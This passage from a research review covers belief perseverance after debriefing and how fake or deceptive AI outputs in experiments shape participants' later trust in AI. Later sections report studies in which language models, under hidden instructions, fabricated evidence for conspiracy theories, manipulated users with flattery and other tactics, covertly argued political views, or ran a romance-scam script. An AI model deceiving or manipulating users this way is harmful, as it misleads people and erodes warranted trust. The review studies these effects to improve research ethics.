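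| What students predicted | Gap with no debriefing or explanation | Gap after debriefing alone | Gap after explanation, then debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more often successful firefighters choose the risky answer than unsuccessful ones (percentage points) | 111.4 | 53.5 (48%) | 74.3 (67%) |
| The same difference on five new questions (percentage points) | 80.6 | 36.0 (45%) | 67.6 (84%) |
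| Which of four new trainees would succeed (largest possible gap: 8) | 5.2 | 0.8 (15%) | 3.8 (73%) |

Students who had only read the case studies kept less than half of the gap, and for the four trainees what remained was small enough to be due to chance. Students who had also explained the pattern kept at least two thirds of it.

In another experiment, with 70 students, everyone who saw the case studies wrote an explanation. A further group, which never saw them and so served as a baseline, expected successful firefighters to choose the risky answer 25.5 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. After debriefing, students who had read about a successful risk-taker put the difference at 36.0 points, and those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter put it at −1.3. Both estimates differed from the baseline in the direction that each group's invented evidence favoured.

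After the debriefing, these students kept between 57% and 71% of the gap, depending on the question. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the students' theories had survived "virtually intact", since the reduction was not statistically significant. That overstates how much survived, and with only ten students in each group that received no debriefing, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction. The experiment in the table did find a significant reduction. Together, the two experiments suggest that debriefing weakened the students' theories considerably but did not restore their earlier beliefs.

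When the researchers interviewed them, the students could describe the debriefing accurately, but they thought it had little to do with their own opinion because the pattern they had studied seemed correct. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker told the researchers, "I don't think your experiment will work", reasoning that nobody would believe that cautious people make better firefighters.

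Keeping a belief in this way is not always a mistake. Anderson and colleagues point out that a fictional example can draw attention to a real cause or remind someone of genuine evidence. Suppose researchers plant errors in a medical program's diagnoses of rare diseases. A doctor may realise that such programs learn from few examples of rare diseases, which remains true after the debriefing. But if the researchers had planted the errors in diagnoses of common diseases, the doctor might have found an equally plausible reason, such as that the program too readily gives the most common diagnosis. The firefighter students had the same problem. The two groups moved in opposite directions from the same starting point, so at least one of them must have moved away from the truth.

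The students are a weak comparison for evaluators because they probably knew little about firefighting and had no chance to test their theories. A doctor who uses AI every day has evidence about it from before the experiment and will get more afterwards. The students also answered within the same session, so their answers do not show how long they held their theories.

### Two explanations of perseverance

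One explanation is that people turn evidence into a causal story. Students who read about a successful risk-taker often described a brave firefighter who saves people while a timid colleague stands by. Students who read about a successful cautious firefighter described one who weighs the danger before acting, and a reckless one who rushes in and endangers everybody. Either story makes sense without the case studies, so it still looks like a reason for the belief after students learn that the case studies were made up.

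The effect of writing an explanation supports this view, and so does what students wrote. Some misunderstood the instruction and only restated that one firefighter had chosen more risks than the other. In the 70-student experiment, students who gave a general reason held their theories more firmly after the debriefing than those who restated the facts. This correlation was weaker in the 60-student experiment and could have been due to chance, but it was significant when Anderson and colleagues combined the two experiments.

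The 60-student experiment also lacked a group that wrote an explanation but was not debriefed, so writing the explanation might have strengthened the belief from the start rather than protected it from the debriefing. Later research supports the causal-story explanation. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews several studies in which explaining why the opposite claim might be true weakened perseverance. People also come up with causal explanations spontaneously, according to the review, so an evaluator who wonders why an AI made a planted error may be strengthening a false belief without any prompting from the researchers.

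Another explanation is that the mind stores a claim and its denial separately. An evaluator might remember both that the AI was wrong half the time and that the researchers staged the errors, but recall only the errors when a colleague later asks whether such systems are any good. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, compare perseverance to the *continued influence effect*, in which people go on using information after its retraction. They also mention jurors, whose verdicts reflect evidence they were told to disregard. The jurors' behaviour fits either explanation, because they could have forgotten the instruction or built a story of the crime around the evidence.

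The two explanations lead to different predictions when people are told beforehand that information is false. On the causal-story explanation, the information should have no effect, because people have no reason to build a story explaining something they know is false. If the mind stores the claim and the denial separately, the claim could still come to mind alone. Suppose researchers told students that they were about to receive a false score, gave them either 24 or 10 out of 25, and then asked them to guess how well they had really done. Higher guesses from the students given 24 would favour separate storage, while similar guesses from both groups would favour the causal-story explanation.

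The result could also be mixed. The students might use the false score to guess how many questions they had answered correctly, but not to judge their ability. Both explanations could then be partly right, because remembering the false score would affect guesses about the score itself, while causal stories would affect broader judgements.

Even so, an effect on the guesses would not prove that the students had failed to retrieve the denial. People's guesses tend to stay close to any number they have recently seen, even an irrelevant one.

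If the mixed result carried over to AI, a forewarned code reviewer would later overestimate how many mistakes the model made during the session, but would not conclude that it is a poor programmer. The comparison is weak because the students would be judging themselves, whereas the reviewer judges a model. The students would also know that the whole score was false, while a reviewer may not know which bugs are planted.

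Research on false memories provides evidence that people can hold a claim and its denial in mind together. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment by Otgaar and colleagues (2013), who used suggestive interviews to persuade people that they had ridden in a hot-air balloon as children. Of those who developed a false memory, more than half gave it up after the debriefing. Another 38% still had some memory of the ride but believed in it less, and only one person still both remembered it and believed in it. One participant accepted that the ride had never happened but said, "I really still have images of the balloon".

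*Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* reports a similar result with doctored videos, which made 20 people more inclined to believe that they had performed actions they had not. After a debriefing, they believed in the faked actions no more than in actions that had not appeared in any video, but their memories of the faked actions did not fade as completely. An evaluator could likewise vividly remember an AI's absurd diagnosis while knowing that a researcher wrote it. A vivid memory therefore does not prove a lasting false belief, and asking evaluators what they remember could exaggerate the harm.

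Both explanations assume that people believe the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus note that they might not, because participants who have just learned that researchers lied to them may suspect that the debriefing is preparation for another trick. A person who doubts the debriefing has a good reason to keep the original belief. None of the firefighter students expressed doubt, but they may have hidden it because they were answering the people who had run the experiment. An evaluator who suspects that an AI company is making excuses for a bad product might also keep quiet.

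### When perseverance weakens or disappears

A belief can persist after a debriefing only if people formed it beforehand. The firefighter students had already found the pattern, which Anderson and colleagues confirmed by asking them. Many evaluators reach the debriefing without such a belief. Students whose adviser was always wrong, and who never learned the correct answers, trusted it about as much as students whose adviser was always right, so they had no low opinion of it that could persist.

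People's feelings about themselves can also limit belief perseverance. People who receive a false failing score tend to stop believing it more readily than onlookers do when they learn it was false, presumably because they are glad the failure was not real. Evaluators have no such motive to think well of an AI system. Some may even enjoy believing that a machine is worse than they are, especially if they think it threatens their job. Studies of people's own failures could therefore underestimate how long evaluators would keep distrusting an AI after a debriefing.

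*Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* shows that beliefs about other people can recover completely. In two experiments, people learned that a researcher had been accused of wrongdoing, and some then learned that the accusation had been dismissed. Those who heard about the exoneration had about as good an opinion of the researcher as people who had never heard the accusation. In one comparison, they had a better opinion of the researcher than people who had read nothing, but the other experiment did not replicate this.

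Belief also fell sharply after debriefing in later studies. In *Unringing the bell*, the share of people who believed in an invented event fell from 52% to 6.8%. In *Debriefing works*, people later found debunked news stories less believable than stories they had not seen before.

One possible reason for the difference is that only some people learned the truth from the correction. People who read an exoneration learned that the researcher did nothing wrong, and people can also learn that a balloon ride never happened. But the students who judged suicide notes learned only that their scores were meaningless, so they still did not know how good they were at the task. The firefighter students still did not know whether risk-takers make better firefighters. Without other information, both groups of students may have relied on the impression they already had.

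If this is right, the wording of a debriefing about AI should matter. Telling evaluators "We made up the errors" withdraws the evidence but doesn't tell them how often a real system errs. If researchers add "the real system is right 90% of the time on cases like these", evaluators have something to believe instead. Researchers can add this only if a real system exists and they have measured its accuracy. The experiments above did not vary this added information alone, so the idea needs a direct test.

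### How much a partly discounted fake output matters

Suppose a debriefing leads an evaluator to discount fake outputs but not disregard them entirely. How much those outputs still affect the evaluator's opinion depends on how many outputs the evaluator saw and how firm the opinion was beforehand. Statisticians can represent the opinion as a *Beta distribution*, Beta(*a*, *b*), with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each right output adds 1 to *a*, and each wrong output adds 1 to *b*.

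Consider an evaluator who starts with Beta(8, 2). The mean is 8/10, so the evaluator expects the system to be right 80% of the time. The opinion is about as firm as one based on ten outputs, eight of them right. The evaluator then sees 20 fake outputs. If they give each one a weight *w* between 0 and 1, their new estimate is

(8 + *w* × number right) / (10 + *w* × 20).

| Fake outputs | Estimate if taken at face value (*w* = 1) | Estimate at 30% weight (*w* = 0.3) | Estimate if fully discarded (*w* = 0) |
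|---|---|---|---|
| 10 right, 10 wrong | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 20 right | 0.93 | 0.875 | 0.80 |

Planted mistakes can leave evaluators too suspicious of AI, and an invented AI that is always right can leave them too trusting.

In the upper row, even a weight of 30% preserves more than half of the change in the evaluator's opinion, because the first few pieces of evidence move an estimate more than later ones. The 70-student firefighter experiment found a similar amount of perseverance, with 57% of the gap remaining on one question. The 30% figure is therefore not extreme, though nobody has measured how much weight evaluators would give fake AI outputs.

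If the threshold for accepting outputs unchecked is 0.75, as in the earlier cost example, an evaluator whose estimate has fallen to 0.69 will start checking everything. If the system really is right 80% of the time, this checking is wasted effort. A weight of only 10% would bring the estimate down to the threshold.

An evaluator with more experience would be much harder to mislead. Their prior might be Beta(80, 20), which has the same mean of 0.80 but is about as firm as an opinion based on 100 outputs. If they took all 20 fake outputs, ten of them wrong, at face value, their estimate would fall only to 90/120, or 0.75. If they gave the fake outputs 30% weight, it would fall to 0.78, and they would go on accepting outputs. This suggests that deception poses a greater risk to people who are new to AI than to those who use it every day, provided they see the fake outputs as evidence about the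 same kind of system.

Later experience can also correct the error, but more easily for people who trust the system too little. The evaluator whose estimate is 0.69 checks every output, and so learns which ones are right. After 20 real outputs, 16 of them right, the estimate is back at 0.75.

Now suppose an evaluator correctly believes that a system is right 70% of the time, with an opinion of Beta(7, 3). This evaluator should check every output. Seeing twenty flawless fake outputs, at 30% weight, raises the evaluator's estimate to 0.81, and the evaluator stops checking. The evaluator will then not see the evidence that would lower the estimate, unless the system's mistakes come to light in some other way.

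## What debriefing corrects and what it leaves

What researchers tell evaluators after an experiment partly determines how much a fake output continues to influence them. A debriefing can be a line at the end of an online survey or a long conversation, and correcting false beliefs is only one of its purposes.

### What a debriefing is for

*Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um, 2024) quotes Sommers and Miller's four purposes of debriefing, which are to remove false beliefs, relieve distress, justify the deception and let participants withdraw their data. A debriefing can do one of these well and another badly. A radiologist might accept that researchers invented a program and still feel humiliated at having missed a cancer on its advice. Another might feel fine and approve of the study but still believe that such programs often miss cancers.

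Um argues that no debriefing can undo the deception itself. People cannot consent to something after it has happened, and withdrawing their data does not give them back the chance to stay out of the study. This objection would stand even if debriefing removed every false belief. Removing false beliefs matters most for later trust in AI, but the other purposes of debriefing may affect that trust too, because someone who feels mistreated may be less willing to believe the explanation.

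Psychologists relied on debriefing long before they had much evidence that it worked. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) traces the first published use of "debriefing" in psychology to Stanley Milgram, whose obedience experiments made participants believe they were giving another person electric shocks. When a critic accused him of harming participants, Milgram replied that he had debriefed them. In 1968, Aronson and Carlsmith proposed that a debriefing should ideally last longer than the experiment.

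Few published studies describe such a thorough debriefing. According to a review cited in *Debriefing works*, less than a quarter of misinformation papers from a six-year period reported debriefing participants about the specific false material. Fewer than 1% reported checking whether the debriefing had worked, according to *Unringing the bell*. Actual practice may be somewhat better, since some researchers, when asked, said they had taken such steps without reporting them.

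### False feedback about oneself

Ross and colleagues found that process debriefing could correct people's views of their own ability. Greenspan and Loftus describe a later revised debriefing by McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007), who explained how they had produced the false feedback. Such revisions tended to work better than a standard debriefing. In an oversight experiment, the equivalent would be to explain how the researchers chose which outputs to alter and what they changed, instead of saying only that they had planted some errors.

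In Miketta and Friese (2019), *Debriefed but still troubled?*, the harm was harder to undo. Across six studies, people received false feedback about their intelligence, or about how attractive and likeable they were. Those given bad feedback reported lower well-being than those given neutral or good feedback, and read more hostility into other people's behaviour.

Miketta and Friese debriefed some participants before measuring these effects. They tried a written debriefing, a debriefing in person, and an essay exercise meant to restore people's sense of worth. All helped somewhat, but none removed the effects. A long, extensive personal debriefing in the last study worked best. Shorter conversations had also left effects behind, so personal contact alone was not enough, and the length or thoroughness of the debriefing probably mattered. Some emotional effects lasted two weeks or more.

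Miketta's thesis reports a similar failure. People played a virtual ball game in which the other players seemed to exclude them. Miketta then gave them a "revised outcome debriefing", supposedly the most effective kind, but it did not significantly improve their mood, and the after-effects lasted several hours.

These results are better evidence about distress than about false beliefs. A participant can accept that nobody really judged them unattractive and still feel bad, because it hurt when they believed it. Distress can also last without any deception, as when Miketta showed people disturbing film clips and some still reported after-effects three weeks later.

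Most evaluators face a milder experience than this. Still, learning that they missed several planted errors could be unpleasant, especially for specialists whose colleagues will hear about it. If evaluators come to associate that feeling with AI, they might avoid a real system without holding any false belief about its accuracy. The hostility finding makes this somewhat more plausible because it shows that an experiment changed how people interpreted others' behaviour, but nobody in those studies was judging an AI system.

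### Naming what was false

Other researchers have tested whether debriefing removes false information about the world. Greenspan and Loftus showed students a short video in which a thief steals a wallet while a woman in a grey jacket shouts at the victim. Some students then answered leading questions implying that the jacket was red and that the thief had stolen a camera, and many of them accepted these details.

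In the first experiment, with 373 students, a research assistant read a typical debriefing aloud to those who had received the false details, telling them that the study had included misinformation and why the researchers had needed to deceive them. About five days later, 75% of the students who had accepted the red jacket still chose it on a memory test, and 63% of those who had accepted the camera still chose the camera.

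In the second experiment, 439 students received no debriefing, the typical debriefing, or an enhanced one. The enhanced debriefing also described how memory errors arise, what they can lead to in court, and how normal they are. It identified the camera as a false detail but did not mention the jacket. The table shows how many of the students who had accepted each false detail still gave it about eight days later.

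| Debriefing | Still said the thief stole a camera | Still said the jacket was red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Enhanced, naming only the camera | 18% | 74% |

After the enhanced debriefing, students who had received the false detail about the camera were no more likely to report it than students who had never received it. The general explanation of memory errors did almost nothing to correct the same students' belief about the jacket, so such an explanation was not enough on its own. Naming the error may not be enough on its own either, because Greenspan and Loftus did not test it within a typical debriefing, and earlier studies that named the error had mixed results.

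Students could not tell how well their debriefing had worked. Those who received the typical version and those who received the enhanced version both gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 when asked whether it had explained what really happened in the experiment. Researchers who rely on such ratings could conclude that a debriefing had succeeded when most misled participants still believed the deception.

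Many oversight experiments present dozens of outputs, and a debriefing that mentions errors without identifying them resembles the typical debriefing. The general practitioners who judged skin lesions, for example, received an email explaining that the diagnoses had not always been accurate. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis and never learned which one it was could go on misreading similar lesions.

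In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) exposed people to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. This raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with a group that read unrelated material. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in that group. The experiment shows that debriefed participants remained more hesitant than people who had never seen the misinformation, but it does not show whether the debriefing helped, because the 5.9-point difference between participants with and without a debriefing could have been chance.

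Standard debriefings worked more consistently on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Clayton and colleagues suggest that people hold few strong beliefs about such things. Beliefs about AI could be weak, strong or anywhere in between. Someone with no opinion of a food-recognition program may easily stop believing what an experiment taught them about it, whereas someone who already distrusts AI may keep believing evidence of its failures.

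Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. Immediately after measuring the effect of the misinformation, they showed participants a detailed fact-check and required them to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for research. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

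The researchers tested these elements together, so it is unclear which helped. People used the button to affirm the correct statement and then answered questions about the same subject, so some may have repeated what they had just agreed to. Clayton and colleagues say they do not know whether the change was sincere or would last.

### Corrections that lasted for days

Two follow-up studies suggest that the effects of a specific debriefing can last for days. In *Debriefing works*, readers of an Irish news website saw two of four invented stories about COVID-19, such as a report that coffee protects against severe symptoms. The researchers then showed them each invented story again, said they had made it up, and gave accurate information on the subject. A week later, 1,547 people rated the stories they had seen at 18.9 out of 100 for truthfulness, compared with an average of 28.9 for invented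 stories in the original study.

The stories also had no harmful effect on what people planned to do, such as getting vaccinated. But one story, which linked the designers of a contact-tracing app to the data firm Cambridge Analytica, was harder to correct. Even after a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, 21.6% still believed it. The researchers debriefed every group because they did not want to leave people misinformed during a pandemic. Without an undebriefed group for comparison, some of the fall in belief may have had other causes, such as news that readers saw during the week.

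*Unringing the bell* describes a harder test. Researchers persuaded 123 people to consider a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre at age five. They built the story from details supplied by a relative, usually the participant's mother, and discussed it in two video interviews. By the end, 52% said they believed it had happened, and another 13.8% said they remembered it.

The interviewer then asked participants to guess which of four childhood events was false, revealed the answer, and explained that the researchers had invented it. Belief in the false event immediately fell to 6.8%. Three days later, it was 8% among the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey. The real fall was probably larger, because the researchers asked everyone about belief after the debriefing but had previously asked only participants who did not remember the event.

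At follow-up, only two people remembered the event and believed it had happened, and both seemed to be thinking of another time they had got lost. The debriefing may have worked so well because it was slow, personal and about a single event. An evaluator who has seen 90 X-rays with 12 false verdicts has much more to correct.

### When an AI argued for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a correction given after an AI had misled people. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The consent form warned that information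 in the study might be inaccurate.

Participants whom the model had tried to convince of the theory then received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. Next they chatted with a new copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the hidden instructions, and was tasked with rebutting each false claim.

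| Average change in belief from the starting point (0–100 scale) | Experiment 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Experiment 2: standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Same people, after the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Other people, after the model argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

One participant started 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% during the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, corrections again reversed the effect.

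Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the deception, which is true relative to people's starting beliefs. But the correction was also a conversation with an AI that argued against the theory, and such conversations lower belief even in people who were never misled. In the first experiment, participants who were misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below their starting point, compared with 12.1 points for those who heard only the case against the theory. This gap of about six points, which was almost ten in the second experiment, could be a remnant of the deception. The comparison is rough because the correcting model and the persuading model had different instructions, but it suggests that false evidence can keep some influence even after belief falls below its starting point.

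Participants also rated how far they agreed with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, agreement rose by 0.52 points among people whom the model had argued into a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. Every group had a persuasive conversation, so some of the rise might have come from having a lively chat or from answering the same question twice. The difference between the groups is small, and the article is inconsistent about which gained more. In an analysis that combines all four experiments, trust was slightly higher among people who heard the case against the theory.

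Costello and colleagues measured trust before the correction and do not report measuring it again afterward. People who learned that the AI had misled them may have kept their extra half point of trust, returned to their earlier level, or fallen below it. The results on belief don't show which of these happened.

Participants changed their minds in response to a second AI minutes after learning that the first had misled them, which is indirect evidence that they hadn't stopped trusting AI altogether. But they may have found the second AI's arguments convincing regardless of the source, or the written disclosure may have caused much of the change before the second conversation began.

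Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction. A debriefing that relies on an AI to correct false beliefs may therefore work least well on people whose trust the experiment has damaged.

### Dropping a claim and resetting trust in its source

Most of these experiments measured whether people stopped believing a claim, such as that the jacket was red or that coffee protects against COVID-19. An evaluator's later behaviour depends more on what they think of the source. Suppose an AI program marks an X-ray as normal and a radiologist agrees. The debriefing reveals that the patient has cancer and that a researcher chose the program's verdict. Once the radiologist sees the tumour, they immediately stop believing that the X-ray is normal, but seeing it doesn't help them decide how much to trust the next program.

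A debriefing does no harm if it leaves people believing a false claim less than they did before the experiment, and Costello and colleagues welcomed such a fall in conspiracy beliefs. But a similar fall in trust in AI would be a harmful side effect. Trust should return to its earlier level, assuming that the fake outputs revealed nothing about real systems. If an evaluator's trust is 5 out of 7 before a study and rises to 5.5 during it, a score of 5.5 after the debriefing means the experiment has left too much trust, while a score of 4 means it has created distrust. Researchers can detect either problem only if they measure trust both before the task and after the debriefing.

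A debriefing can also correct a false claim while misleading people about its source. Danry and colleagues may have done this by telling participants that some of the AI's feedback was deceptive without saying who had arranged the deception. Testing whether participants still believed the headlines would detect the correction but not a mistaken belief about the source.

Some results hint that debriefings can spread doubt beyond the claims they correct. In *Debriefing works*, people at the follow-up also saw invented stories that were new to them. They rated these at 22.1 out of 100 for truthfulness, again below the original average of 28.9, and were less likely to report false memories of them. But they were no better than before at telling true stories from invented ones by memory, so this looks more like general caution than skill at spotting fakes.

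The new stories came in a survey from the same researchers who had deceived these participants a week earlier, so it is unclear whether the participants had grown warier of news in general or only of news from those researchers. The study did not separate the two, and the researchers suggest testing people with misinformation from other sources.

The doctored-video experiment, *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, contains a similar hint. After the 20 participants learned which clips were fake, their belief that they had performed the genuine actions also fell, from 7.15 to 6.48 on an eight-point scale. The researchers attribute this to the four hours between the two tests. That is plausible, but without a group that waited four hours and was not debriefed, they could not rule out that learning about the fakes had made people doubt the real clips.

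Greenspan and Loftus found the opposite when the debriefing was precise. Students who had never accepted the false camera and received the enhanced debriefing became more confident in their answer about the stolen item, from 3.37 to 3.81 out of 5. Knowing exactly what was false may have made it easier to trust the rest. Evaluators who learn which outputs the researchers altered might likewise stay confident in the outputs a real model produced unaided.

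The shopping-centre study comes closer to testing trust in a source, because participants thought that the false story came from a relative. The interviewers made clear that the researchers had invented it. An evaluator's debriefing would need to explain, in much the same way, that a real AI system was not responsible for the deception. The follow-up survey asked about participants' relationships with their relatives, but *Unringing the bell* does not report the answers.

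The case of the exonerated researcher, discussed earlier, is more direct evidence that trust in a source can recover. But as far as readers knew, the news of the exoneration did not come from the accuser. In a debriefing, the same researchers who made the AI look bad tell participants that this impression was false.

### Believing people who have just admitted lying

There is little sign in the shopping-centre study that participants suspected the debriefing was another trick, although a debriefing may raise that suspicion. The interviewers asked the eight people who still believed the event had happened to explain why. Four thought their relative had misremembered, and three gave other reasons, for instance that it seemed like the kind of thing that would have happened. Nobody said the interviewer was now lying, although the interviewers could suggest that answer.

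It would have been awkward for participants to tell an interviewer that they still believed the false memory. Partly to reduce this pressure, a different researcher sent the survey three days later, and belief remained low. But 22 of the 123 participants did not reply, and the researchers acknowledge that people who felt aggrieved may have been less likely to respond. Under the Irish professional code they followed, psychologists should "re-establish trust" after deceiving people, but the study reports only whether participants gave up the false memory and belief.

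Greenspan and Loftus discuss a model by Scoboria and Henkel of how people respond when told that a memory is false. They may give up the memory, defend it, reject what they have heard, or comply, which means going along with the correction without being persuaded. Compliance is a particular risk in a debriefing, because the researcher has authority and the participant usually wants to leave on good terms. In the shopping-centre study, 17% said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer when discussing the false event, and people who go along with a false story may also go along with its correction.

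Participants can also check some corrections more easily than others. Someone who learns that a childhood event never happened can ask their mother, and someone who learns that a news story was invented can look it up. An evaluator who hears that a researcher secretly instructed a model to mislead usually cannot confirm this alone. The researchers could show the hidden instructions, but a suspicious evaluator might wonder whether they are genuine.

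Even moderate doubt could affect reliance. Take the evaluator from the earlier example who saw ten right and ten wrong fake outputs. This person should estimate a system's accuracy at 80% if the debriefing is true, and at 60% if the outputs were real after all. If they think there is a 70% chance that the debriefing is true, their overall estimate is

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.74.

That is just below the threshold of 0.75, so the evaluator would start checking every output. If the evaluator were 80% confident in the debriefing, the estimate would be 0.76, and the evaluator would keep accepting the outputs. Explaining belief perseverance more clearly would not change the more doubtful evaluator's mind, because that evaluator doubts the researchers' honesty.

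## Trust in AI after the deception is revealed

Several of the experiments described so far measured trust in AI during the task or just after it, but not after the researchers told participants about the deception. They therefore cannot show whether distrust spreads to other AI systems once people know they were deceived. One recent experiment comes closer to testing this because it asked people about AI assistants in general both before the deception and after the researchers revealed it.

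### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, analysed the responses of 488 people in the United States who sought advice from a chatbot. Participants picked a topic, such as whether overworking leads to better results, and exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot. It ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the researchers had secretly instructed to steer people towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

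After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label appeared under each reply that used one of the tactics, and participants could click to see the suspicious phrase and its possible aim. The other 250 used the same chatbot without warnings. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with warnings.

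The researchers then told everyone that the chatbot had been following instructions to manipulate them, and explained its aim. Participants rated its advice again, then rated four statements about AI assistants in general, which they had also rated before the chat. The researchers named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples in the survey and noted that the questions were not about any specific assistant.

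| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | Unwarned: before the chat → after the reveal | Warned: before the chat → after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would be comfortable acting on their advice without double-checking it | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

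Seven of the eight averages fell by more than chance would explain. The eighth, the unwarned participants' belief that assistants have their users' interests in mind, barely changed.

Participants' agreement that AI assistants are honest fell most, by about half a point in each group. Before the chat, 67% had rated this statement above the midpoint of the scale. Only 31% had been comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without checking it, so the drop on that statement mostly means that cautious people became slightly more cautious.

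The reveal probably caused most of the fall in trust among participants who had not been warned. Just before it, their trust in the chatbot's good intentions was still fairly high, at 5.02 out of 7. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, people who had been talked into a false belief even reported slightly more trust in AI before the correction. This supports the earlier suggestion that when evaluators do not notice a deception, any distrust starts at the debriefing.

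The warnings protected people's opinions about the topic, but not their trust in AI. The warned group lost at least as much trust as the unwarned group on every statement, although the difference was clear only for the statement about users' best interests. This may be because the labels repeatedly described the chatbot's hidden motives, whereas the unwarned group learned about them all at once at the end. A study could test this by including a group that sees labels for the tactics but not the motives.

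### Advice from an exposed chatbot

People could also go on trusting the chatbot that had misled them. Participants rated, out of 7, how much they agreed that they planned to act on at least some of its advice. Before the reveal, the average rating was 4.24 among unwarned participants and 3.23 among warned participants. After the reveal, these fell to 3.63 and 2.81. Although the unwarned participants now also knew about the hidden aim, they were still more willing to follow the advice than the warned participants had been before the reveal.

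This looks like belief perseverance, since the advice kept some of its credibility after participants learned why the chatbot had given it. But participants may also have wanted to stay consistent with the rating they gave minutes earlier. The two groups may also have received different advice, because the chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted. And the statement was about only "some" of the advice, so a participant could agree with it while planning to use only the harmless parts.

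If perseverance is part of the explanation, a reveal can leave people with too much trust in the system that misled them and less trust in systems that did not. A debriefing about fake outputs would then have to lower trust in the first system and might also have to restore trust in the others. The lower trust in those other systems may be better calibrated if people trusted them too much before.

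### What the experiment cannot settle

No group in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot. Some of the fall in trust might have come from answering the same questions twice, or from half an hour of thinking about AI. An honest chat might equally have raised trust, in which case the damage is greater than the table shows. Participants also answered no questions about AI in general between the chat and the reveal, so the separate effect of each can only be inferred.

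Participants gave their final ratings minutes after reading, in a partial debriefing, that a chatbot had manipulated them. Some may have given the lower ratings they thought the researchers expected. The full debriefing, which explained the purpose of the study, came after the last question, so the ratings don't capture any trust it may have restored.

Of the 238 warned participants, 58 discussed whether AI can help with decisions, communication or mental health, and the chatbot tried to convince them that it can. Its arguments might have raised their trust in AI, or learning that the arguments were manipulative might have lowered it more than learning of manipulation on another topic would have. Smith and colleagues do not report the general ratings separately by topic.

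Most importantly, the experiment did not measure participants' later behaviour, so it is unclear whether someone whose comfort in acting without checking fell from 3.3 to 3.0 would check more answers. Nor did it test whether participants would accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones from a system of known accuracy. The study also examined persuasion, not mistakes in a task such as reading X-rays. Learning that researchers altered some diagnoses might affect an evaluator's trust differently from learning that a chatbot was working against them.

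### Two longer deceptions with no rating after the truth

Two experiments deceived people for longer, and either could have shown how trust changes afterward, but neither reports a measure of trust in AI after disclosure.

In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 people used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The consent form had mentioned that participants might see persuasive information.

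At the end of the eight weeks, this group's trust in the chatbot and attitudes to AI were similar to those of people who had used an unaltered version. However, the group found the chatbot slightly more biased and, on a five-point scale, was 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. A trust rating alone would not have shown this small change, and it can also fail to show changes in reliance.

These results show how people felt while the deception was still secret. Velez and colleagues report neither a debriefing nor any later rating of trust. They planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the effect on political views was so small. Even the result before disclosure is weak evidence about heavier deception, because 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income.

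An earlier test on the same platform gives a rough idea of how long a small, uncorrected influence can last. For about a week, the researchers told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever a user raised the subject. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 at around nine weeks, by which time it could have been chance. Trust in AI might fade or recover at a different pace, but this result is a reason not to assume a change measured within minutes will be permanent.

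The other experiment involved a stronger personal deception. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. They believed both were human, but one was a language model following an agenda adapted from romance scams, in which criminals build an emotional bond before asking for money. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The language model persuaded 46% of participants, while the human partners persuaded 18%.

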